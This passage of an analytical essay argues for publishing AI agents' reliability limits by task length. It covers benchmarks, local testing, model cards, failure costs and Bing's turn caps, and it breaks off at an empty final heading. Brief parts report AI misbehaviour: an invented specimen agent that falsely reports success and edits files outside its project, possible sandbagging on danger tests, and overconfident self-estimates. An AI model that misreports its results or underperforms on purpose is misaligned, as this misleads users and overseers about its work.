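A second round in November gave a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI, an index of benchmarks. A top score on such an index therefore doesn't show that a model's work would be acceptable at a particular workplace.

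But Epoch's results are also biased. Its researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once models master it understates how much of the whole job they can do.

The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with that of a paid professional and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. The results are weak evidence about a limit for software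 tasks, because the standard is high and many of the projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional models. But the fact that such capable models fail most of these projects is a good reason not to apply that limit to other work.

### Changes to the setup

Users rarely copy the developer's setup exactly and usually use a different scaffold. In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They consider it an open question how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

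A change of scaffold may not shift every model's results in the same direction. When METR changed its testing software, one model's horizon rose by a third and another's fell by a sixth, though much of this may have been noise. A user therefore can't correct for a different scaffold by applying a standard discount. Scaffold changes also affect comparisons over time. The Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger scaffolds, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both improvements, and a user who uses a newer model without the stronger scaffold shouldn't expect the whole gain.

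Budgets differ even more. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's success rates come from people who can let an agent run for hours or launch several at once. A small firm that stops each run at $5 is using a different system, so it needs a limit measured with a similar budget.

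Missing tools or permissions can make a task impossible. An agent that can read a bug report but not the server's logs may have no way to find the fault. A user who gives an agent access to email or payments may let it finish more tasks, but the developer's tests may never have covered the mistakes that this access makes possible.

Test designers write complete instructions to be fair to people and agents who know nothing else about the task. An employee who has worked on a system for years, however, may write "fix the login problem from last week" and leave out everything a colleague would already know. The agent then has to find the missing context or guess it. An office that wanted to match the test conditions closely would write its requests as if to a new contractor.

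When the developer releases a new version, the old limit will often be too strict, which is somewhat inconvenient for the user but harmless. Cotra points out that Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% horizon more than twice as long.

A new version of a model may have a better average score but fail at something the old version did well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. If both scores are shares of tasks completed, Astra failed 27.4% of the tasks, and Sol could have completed all of those. The actual number of tasks that only Sol completed is surely much smaller. But a company that has automated one particular job can't tell from a higher average whether the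 new version will do that job as well.

### What a local acceptance test can establish

The most direct way to address all these differences is to try the agent on one's own work before relying on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the basic procedure, which is to choose tasks that people regularly do, see how well an AI does them, and repeat this as models improve. A user checking an envelope statement only needs to find out whether the stated success rate holds for their own mix of tasks, scaffold and budget.

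An office might draw tasks at random from the past few months of finished work, because staff would probably pick the tidy or memorable ones. The agent should get only the information that was available when the work began, which takes care because the finished answer may be in the same folder. The people who normally approve such work should then decide whether they would accept the agent's result. Mixing in some work by colleagues, without revealing who did what, would show how often the reviewers reject human work.

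Such a test can be cheap because it doesn't need new measurements of human time, which are a major expense for a public benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. An office already knows roughly how long its own tasks took, and it hardly needs to know the length when testing one recurring job.

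Even a very small test can expose a serious mismatch between documented and actual reliability. Suppose the documentation lists a 95% success rate, but the agent's true rate in the office is 62%. On ten randomly chosen office tasks, the agent would have an 80% chance of failing three or more. If its true rate were 95%, that chance would be only about 1%.

Confirming a high success rate is much harder, and a small office may not have the 59 comparable tasks needed to support a 95% claim. It could instead combine its own small test with the developer's larger one, and use the local result mainly to check that its tasks resemble those in the developer's suite.

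A test of this size will almost certainly miss a failure as rare as an agent deleting a customer's records once in 1,000 runs. Other mistakes are found only after reviewers have approved the work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results by an internal model on October 6. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A reviewer who accepted the three manuscripts on the first day would have recorded them as successes.

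The result also goes out of date. Staff who see an agent pass will start giving it harder work, as OpenAI's researchers did with longer and higher-level tasks, so its work will differ more from the tasks they tested. The result may also no longer hold after a change of model version or scaffold. An office can rerun its test tasks after each such change, provided it adds recent tasks to keep the set similar to the agent's current work. It can also have someone check a random sample of the agent's ordinary output each month, which would reveal a falling success rate even if nobody had noticed a change in the tasks.

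## Writing the envelope into model documentation

A user who tests an agent on their own work needs a published figure to compare the result with, and the natural place for it is the document the developer releases with the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish long documents of this kind, full of test results. But the developers ran many of those tests to find out how dangerous a model might be, so the results give users little help in judging how long a task to delegate.

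### From model cards to system cards

In the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record for each trained model. One field lists the uses the developer intends and those it considers out of scope. Other fields name the conditions that might change performance and give results for each one, alone and in combination. The paper's sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, breaks down the program's errors by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also warns against using the program to judge people's emotions.

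If the smile detector's documentation reported results by task length instead of age and gender, it would contain most of an envelope statement. But people use a language model for thousands of jobs, not just one.

Google still uses the name "model card", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes these documents as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. For example, Anthropic's card of September 2026 covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Google puts much of its risk material in a separate Safety & Security Report.

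Researchers have also proposed cards for the tests. A benchmark card records what a test measures, where its tasks came from and how it scores them. An evaluation card records how somebody ran a test on a particular model. An envelope entry needs both kinds of information.

Outsiders can also fill in a documentation form. The AI Agent Index documents agents using what their developers have published, and enters "None found" where they have published nothing. One Google agent has this entry under sandboxing, which means isolating an agent from systems it shouldn't touch. The form shows readers that the information is missing, whereas a developer writing its own card can leave the subject out.

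Google has promised to document something close to an envelope. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, according to Fortune (2025). The following year it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It later published a six-page card, and Fortune reports that an AI governance expert found the card's information on safety tests "meager".

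### What recent documents tell users

The announcements for the newest models describe the work each model is for, but not how long or complex a task it can handle reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says Astra is for "your hardest projects" and Sol is for "everyday work". Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presents Google's model as suited to real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense. A user can't tell from either description whether a two-day project is too long for the model.

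Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, states that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. This can be true even if the model usually fails at long tasks. Suppose the new model succeeds at 98% of ten-minute tasks and the old one at 95%. For three-day tasks, the rates are 40% and 15%. The lead grows from 3 points to 25, but the new model fails most of the three-day tasks.

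According to the same announcement, when Fable 5's safeguards catch a query on certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though presumably more often in long sessions, which contain more queries. A success rate measured without these substitutions wouldn't apply to sessions where they occur.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. The 30 hours are the model's working time, not the time a person would need, and one success isn't enough to establish a success rate.

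The cards themselves are more detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, lists agentic performance, advanced coding, long documents or mixed media, and algorithm development in its intended-use field. For known limitations and acceptable use, it refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published three months earlier. If the newer model had become worse at something, the shared entry would not show it.

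The Gemini 3.1 Pro card lists limits of one million input tokens and 64,000 output tokens. However, the amount of text is a poor guide to the length of a task, because a week's work may start from a few lines of instructions and a question about an enormous file may take a minute to answer.

The ten chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover subjects such as harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards, health, hallucinations, alignment and dangerous capabilities. Some of this would help a user who delegates work, especially the tests of whether the model respects restrictions and whether it misleads users when a search tool breaks. No chapter covers how long a task the model can complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which an envelope entry would also need. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the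 card also reports OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can rank models, but it doesn't convert into a task length.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But people did the work alongside the model, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimate therefore measures how much work the model helped people produce, not whether that work was reliable.

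The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Any scientist would want to know this, but Anthropic reports it under biological threats, where someone planning an ordinary literature review is unlikely to look.

This table gives an example of the nearest thing to each part of an envelope statement in documents about recent models:

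| Part of the statement | Nearest entry | What a user still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 15 working days to reproduce reports written with Claude Mythos 5.2 | How often the model's work is correct |
| Reliability level | "Almost 100%" for Gemini 3.1 Pro on three tests of whether it can work out facts about its own situation | A rate for work that people delegate |
| Setup | Gemini 3.1 Pro's cybersecurity results with and without its Deep Think reasoning mode, allowing for cost | The same comparison for ordinary work |
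| Interval | 75 to 350 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from METR | An interval at a success rate above 50% |
| Domain | Coding, knowledge work and cyber defense for Gemini 4 Argon | A limit for each domain |
| Uses advised against | Some biology and cybersecurity tasks, which Claude Fable 5.1 blocks | Tasks at which the model is unreliable |

The first four entries come from assessments of danger. The last covers tasks that Anthropic blocks because the model might succeed at them and cause harm. An envelope statement should instead warn users away from tasks the model will probably fail at.

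### Upper bounds and lower bounds

People who assess danger need to know the most a model might do, because underestimating the model could leave a harmful ability unnoticed. For this reason, Google sets an alert threshold below each level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level.

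METR similarly wanted its software tests of Claude Mythos 5 to give "a quick upper-bound" on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Users need to know a task length at which the model succeeds, but this judgment gives only one at which it probably falls short.

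METR's later reports also address danger. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to help judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 performed substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

A developer who wants a reliability limit has to make nearly every choice in the opposite direction:

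| Choice | To find the most a model might do | To find what users can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and budget | The best available | What users normally have |
| Repeated runs of a task | Count the task if any run succeeds | Count it only if every run succeeds, or use the average |
| Failures caused by the setup | Fix the setup and run again | Keep them if users would meet the same fault |
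| Uncertainty | Use the upper end of the interval | Use the lower end |

Requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly can by itself greatly lower its score. If an agent succeeds in three of six runs of a task, someone assessing danger would record that it can do the task, but its pass^2, the chance that two of those runs picked at random both succeeded, is 20%.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of how one interval gives two figures. In November 2025, METR put the model's 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a central estimate of 162 minutes. An assessor deciding whether the model could automate AI research should assume the horizon is 350 minutes, because if a model with that horizon would be safe, a weaker one would be too. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5.

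A user should start from the 75-minute figure. The agent still fails half the time at that length, and METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. For an 80% success rate, the user's limit is therefore about 12 to 19 minutes, roughly a twentieth or less of the six hours used in the danger assessment. This conversion is rough because METR would calculate a separate interval for the 80% horizon. The six-hour figure is right for the danger assessment, but a company that used it to plan work would badly overestimate the length of task the agent can complete reliably.

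The two purposes also need different tasks. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, warns that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Finding the limit of what a model can do requires tasks it fails, and few of those remain. A lower bound is easier in this respect because it rests on tasks the model completes. If an agent completed all 59 of a varied set of eight-hour tasks of one kind, the developer could claim 95% reliability at eight hours for that kind of work without knowing where the agent would begin to fail. A suite that is too easy for danger assessments could therefore still support an envelope statement.

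A model that recognizes a test can skew the results in either direction. In a danger assessment, it might hide an ability, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on deliberate underperformance in its biological and chemical tests. In a reliability test, it might work more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

### What the European form asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build products on them. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet this requirement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

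The form asks for these kinds of information:

- the model's name, release date, and any earlier model it is based on
- its architecture, size, and the types and maximum sizes of its inputs and outputs
- how the developer distributes and licenses it
- its acceptable use policy, its intended uses, and the kinds of system that can include it
- the hardware and software it requires
- how the developer trained it, on what data, and with how much computing power and energy

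The EU's Model Documentation Form has no field for task length, success rate or scaffold. Under intended uses, the developer can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts, so the form can be complete without naming any task the model does badly. For the most powerful models, the EU AI Act also requires a description of evaluation results and of how the developer looked for limitations, but this goes to regulators.

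Developers who sign the code also agree to give companies that build on their models the further information they need for a good understanding of those models' capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. A company that builds a bookkeeping agent could ask for success rates on long bookkeeping tasks, but the developer probably wouldn't have to measure a rate it didn't already have.

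Forms like this probably influence what developers publish. The headings in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card closely match the form's, including model dependencies, inputs, outputs, distribution, hardware and acceptable usage. A few months after the code appeared, Google DeepMind noted in the Gemini 3 Pro card that the card contained more information than earlier ones. If the form had a field for reliability by task length, developers would have to fill it in or visibly leave it empty.

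### A specimen entry

The entry below would support the earlier example claim about Model X, which promised 95% success on Python repairs of up to 30 minutes, with 90% confidence. **All the figures are invented.**

| Field | Specimen entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of September 15, 2026 |
| Setup | File editor and command line; no internet; up to $20 and three hours per run; no human help |
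| Kind of task | Repairing reported faults in Python programs that already have automated tests. The developer drew 380 faults at random, each from a different project, before running the agent |
| Measure of length | Time for an experienced programmer who is new to the project, from two timed attempts per task |
| Test of success | The repair passes tests the agent hasn't seen, and a maintainer of the project would accept it |
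| Results by length | See the next table |
| Results by complexity | On tasks of 20 to 30 minutes: 149 of 150 with complete instructions, 47 of 50 with gaps in the instructions |
| Known exclusions | Untested: programs without automated tests, other languages, live systems. Unreliable in a separate trial: faults that span several programs (11 of 20) |
| Conduct | Two of 380 runs changed files outside the project. No run took an action that nobody could undo. The agent reported success in 9 of its 25 failed runs |
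| Date | Tested October 5–16, 2026 |
| Conditions for retesting | Any change of model, scaffold or default budget, or 10 or more failures in a monthly sample of 100 ordinary tasks within the limit |

These are the results by length, with one run per task. The lower bounds have 95% confidence, rounded down:

| Human completion time | Successes | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% |
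| 20–30 minutes | 196 of 200 | 98% | 95% |
| 30–60 minutes | 54 of 60 | 90% | 81% |
| 1–2 hours | 45 of 60 | 75% | 64% |

The developer tested most heavily just below the limit. Four failures in 200 are the most that would support a claim of 95% success, and a fifth failure would have forced the developer to lower either the limit or the promised success rate. Each of the first two rows has a 5% chance of overstating the true rate, so together they support the claim with at least 90% confidence.

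The rows above 30 minutes are also worth publishing. A programmer who checks every repair anyway may accept an agent that succeeds at three quarters of one-hour tasks, and can use the table to choose a longer limit.

The results by complexity would change the limit for some users. When the instructions had gaps, the agent still succeeded on 94% of tasks, but because only 50 were tested, the lower bound on its success rate is just 85%. An office whose staff write one-line requests should use the 85% figure, even though its tasks are within the time limit.

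The entry's known exclusions list work the developer hasn't tested separately from work the agent did badly. A user might reasonably try the first kind on a small scale, but has good reason to avoid the second. Tasks the developer blocks as dangerous belong in the acceptable use policy rather than in either list.

The conduct field records that the agent took no irreversible actions in 380 runs. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one run in 125 includes such an action. The agent also falsely reported success in more than a third of its failed runs, which matters to anyone who relies on its summaries.

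The rule for retesting needs a numerical threshold, or staff will explain away each bad month. A sample of 100 tasks would contain ten or more failures only about 3% of the time if the true success rate were 95%, but about 94% of the time if it had fallen to 85%.

### Objections to publishing a limit

**The figures would be out of date within months.** OpenAI published four documents in 75 days: the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26, and the GPT-6.2 card on November 17. Outside evaluators can't always keep up. METR warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

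The developer can keep pace more easily because it has each model before release. The slow part of the work is timing how long humans take on the tasks, and those times can be reused for each new model, so testing a new version mostly means running the same tasks again. That typically takes METR a week or two. Developers already test each major model for danger before release and could test reliability during the same weeks. They would have to replace some tasks regularly, in case a model had trained on them.

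**Developers would choose tasks that make their models look good.** This problem is more serious, and it can arise even when developers are honest. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 94% on each of 20 kinds of task, and the developer tests each kind with 59 runs. The chance of a perfect score on any one kind is under 3%, but the chance of at least one perfect score among the 20 is 41%. A developer who published only the perfect score would be claiming 95% reliability, which is higher than the agent's true rate.

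Registering the tasks and the pass mark in advance, then publishing every result, would prevent this, but a developer could still choose easy kinds of work. To prevent that, somebody else has to choose the tasks, and current arrangements for outside testing give developers a good deal of influence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for its system cards, although METR signed off on the final text. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR disclosed all of this, and nothing suggests that the conclusions were wrong. But a buyer would have more reason to trust a limit if the tester had chosen the tasks and could publish without permission.

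One objection is that people would take one number and ignore the conditions. METR's experience supports this. It has had to explain on its web page that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. A table with several lengths and success rates is harder to reduce to a headline, though some people would still do it.

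Withholding the figures wouldn't prevent misreading, because users already have other numbers to misread. Someone who hears that Fable 5.2 worked on a famous proof for 30 hours may well conclude that it can handle 30 hours of any work. A published limit of 30 minutes at 95% reliability, for a named kind of task, would at least be intended to help users decide how long a task to give the model.

Timing two programmers on each of the specimen's 380 tasks would take about 460 hours, assuming typical times near the middle of each band, and the runs would cost at most $7,600. A large developer could easily afford this, though a small company might struggle. The cost repeats for each kind of work, so nobody could test everything a general model can do. A fair compromise would be to test the uses the developer advertises, starting with the three named fields in the case of Gemini 4 Argon.

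The time that testing takes is a much stronger objection for long tasks. The smallest test of a 95% reliability claim uses 59 tasks, and timing two people on each would take 4,720 hours if each task took 40 hours. Developers will therefore probably document limits well below the longest tasks their models sometimes complete, and for work that takes weeks, the accurate entry will often be "not measured".

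## Turning a documented limit into a restriction on use

A developer that publishes success rates for several task lengths still can't tell a user which length to stop at, because that depends on how much harm a failure would do. A company that uses an agent to draft internal notes can tolerate failures that would seriously harm a company using it to send payments.

### What a failure costs

Suppose a success is worth V and a failure that nobody notices costs D. If an agent succeeds with probability S and nobody reviews the result, the expected gain is S × V − (1 − S) × D. Delegating the task beats leaving it undone only if that gain is positive:

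S/(1 − S) > D/V

The left side is the odds of success, so a user can read the longest acceptable task off the success curve. For GPT-5 the limits would be:

| Cost of a failure, compared with the value of a success | Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 137 minutes |
| 4 times | 80% | 25 minutes |
| 10 times | 91% | 8 minutes |
| 20 times | 95% | 3.5 minutes |
| 100 times | 99% | 29 seconds |

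The last three rows extend the curve into a range where the data barely support it, and newer models would have longer limits in every row. But for any model with a curve this steep, if a failure does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the limit is about a fortieth of what it would be if the two were equal.

The required success rate is often higher when a person could do the task instead. Suppose a correct report is worth $200, an unnoticed error costs $1,800, and a person could always write the report correctly using $100 of their time. The agent needs a 90% success rate to break even compared with having no report. To break even compared with the person, it needs 95%, because it saves $100 on every report but loses $2,000 on each failure (the value of the report plus the cost of the error).

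A length limit also helps only if the agent is much more reliable on shorter tasks. On the GPT-5 curve, a task one tenth as long has about 6.5 times the odds of success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), where workers scored AI responses to tasks from many occupations, the figure was only 1.3. About 60% of those responses were good enough. Cutting tasks to a tenth of their length would raise that rate to about 66%, and reaching 95% would take more than nine such cuts. For work like that, a length limit is nearly useless, and the user has to review the results.

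### Reviewing the work instead of shortening the limit

A job might divide into 30-minute parts, where an unnoticed failure in any part is as bad as losing ten hours of a skilled person's time. A strict length limit would send every part to that person. Alternatively, the agent could do each part and the person could check it. The table gives the expected loss for one part in minutes of the person's time, using GPT-5's 78% success rate at 30 minutes. It assumes that the person redoes every failed part they find and makes no mistakes.

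| Approach | Person's work | Unnoticed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the part | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent, no review | 0 | 132 | 132 |
| Agent, 8-minute review that finds 90% of failures | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Agent, 8-minute review that finds 75% of failures | 13 | 33 | 46 |

If a reviewer finds 90% of failures, checking each part is better than the shorter limit as long as a review takes less than about 11 minutes. If the reviewer finds fewer than about 81%, the shorter limit is better no matter how quick the review is. A company that plans to rely on review should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting a few.

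Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyze a similar choice mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to check the result. Extra checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. A tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can mean that one should do every task personally while the other should delegate them all.

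The model also gives employers a reason to impose limits. In its illustrative figures, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose the task costs the worker 3 units of effort, of which the employer counts only 0.3 per unit. Then the two of them fare as follows:

| | Worker | Employer |
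|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Worker delegates it and doesn't check | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A worker who is poor at spotting errors would delegate without checking, and the employer would be worse off, even though the worker judged the odds correctly.

### Forms a restriction can take

The simplest restriction is a cap on something software can count, such as messages, steps, minutes or dollars. None of these is the same as task length, which is measured by how long a person would take. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than people, so an agent that works four times as fast could complete a task that takes a person two hours under a 30-minute cap. A spending cap limits how much money a bad run can waste, but a run that hits the cap also fails, so a tight cap can make the agent less reliable.

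Some published product limits, such as Google's token limits and Anthropic's blocks on some biology and cybersecurity tasks, can look like reliability limits but have another purpose.

Requiring approval restricts particular actions, however long the run is. A company might let an agent work all day but make it ask before paying anyone or deleting or publishing anything. Even a long run may contain only a few such actions, and these are the ones a later review can't undo. But the requests have to stay rare. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people check less carefully under time pressure and on complex work, so someone who has to review 200 actions a day will probably approve most of them with little scrutiny.

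Terms of service and company policies usually prohibit particular kinds of use. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, part of a risk framework for the finance industry, gives examples of what such rules are meant to prevent. A model that a firm adopted for client communications ends up producing investment advice, or one meant for summarizing internal reports drafts loan agreements. A rule against this is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish a five-minute job from a week-long one within an approved use.

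A company could make that separation by sending long tasks to people and short ones to agents. Employees already do some of this sorting themselves. In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that most used Claude often but thought they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. A formal rule would require estimating each task's length before anyone starts it, which is hard.

### Bing's five-turn limit

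In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot because the chatbot behaved badly in long ones. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, reports that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers and a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

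In a follow-up post with the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation. Microsoft gave the model's confusion as the reason and didn't mention cost. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

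The five-turn cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, which left a wide margin. Microsoft soon added a turn counter and stoplights below each reply, because people might find it hard to anticipate when they would need to reset the chat. These showed users how close they were to the limit, roughly as the colored markings on an airspeed indicator do for a pilot.

But the posts gave no failure rate at five turns or at 15, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the session cap was too strict. Confusion in long chats also doesn't explain the daily cap, since the model started fresh in every session.

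After a backlash on social media, Microsoft raised the limits about a week later to six turns per session and 60 per day (Endicott, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By June 1 they were 30 and 300 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Thirty turns is twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared. Microsoft had been working on the model, which may well have become steadier, but the June announcement offered no evidence of that. If Microsoft had published a failure rate for each number of turns, users could have seen whether the limit rose because the model had improved or because people disliked the limit.

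### Judging a task before it starts

Bing could count turns exactly, but someone about to give an agent a task can only guess how long a person would need to do it.

Those guesses are only moderately good. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares estimates with tracked times for 1,000 software tickets from open-source projects. Developers who knew the code scored 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking of the tickets by length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only each ticket's title and description, scored nearly as well at 0.44, but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Underestimating long tasks is the more dangerous error because it lets in tasks that a length limit is meant to exclude.

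Estimates from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same weakness when *BRIDGE* tested them on faults in open-source programs. On cybersecurity challenges, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they would take, which would make a limit too strict.

Estimates of task length can be far off even when they are made after the work is finished. METR (2026) had GPT-5 read records of coding sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, in a sample of only 34. If a user mistakes a 90-minute task for a 30-minute one, GPT-5's chance of success is 58% instead of the expected 78%.

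A user also cannot safely set a time cap by asking the model how long it will run. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), leading models gave median estimates that were four to six times too long on tasks that finished within seconds.

Task length is used here only to predict whether the agent will succeed, but asking the model for its chances instead can produce estimates that are far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances on 100 difficult coding tasks. Before starting, when Gemini 3 Pro could read the code but not run or change it, its average estimate was 99%. It succeeded 22% of the time. When a second copy of the model reviewed the finished work, the average estimate was still 77%.

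The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. Given one task that Claude Opus 4.5 completed and one that it failed, its advance estimate was higher for the completed task 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its estimate after seeing the finished work did slightly worse, at 55%, although the difference could be noise. Stopping a run when the agent's confidence fell wouldn't have helped either, because Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, and by about as much in the successes as in the failures. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs did help, cutting its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

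More recent models have the same bias to varying degrees. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured how overconfidence affected models' earnings. They offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks. A success paid $1 and a failure cost $1, so a model should have accepted any task it had a better than even chance of completing. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of their own success, but those estimates were too high. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting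 nearly everything and roughly broke even.

A developer who knows that a model's estimates of its own success run 40 points too high can lower them all, but the lowered estimates are no better at predicting which tasks the model will fail.

Predictors trained on past results may eventually do better. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) predicted the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks without running any agent on them. The predictor used features of the task description and measures of language models' uncertainty as they read a written attempt to reason about the task. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rankings was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. An office's own work counts as a new benchmark until the office has collected results on it.

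For coding tasks, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) improved its predictions by adding the existing code, the tests and a correct solution to the problem description. This is useful to people who design benchmarks, but less so to users, who normally have the code but not the solution they want the agent to write.

Buyers should also ask how a vendor scored its predictor. Krsteski and Meyer show that a predictor that rates every task as equally hard can still score 0.715 on a common measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, just by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. Such a predictor doesn't help a user who has only one agent and needs to know which tasks are hard.

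Without a good way to measure an AI's reliability, people go by impressions. In the controlled simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they delegated to it. A poor first experience could put them off using it even for work it did well. Showing people the AI's measured success rate on a type of task as they decide whether to delegate it might help more than a table in a system card.

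For now, the most practical rule is probably to set limits by task type, using records of how long staff used to take. A company with such records for each type of invoice or repair can decide which types the agent may handle, so nobody has to estimate how long each new one would take.

### Legal duties to follow a stated limit

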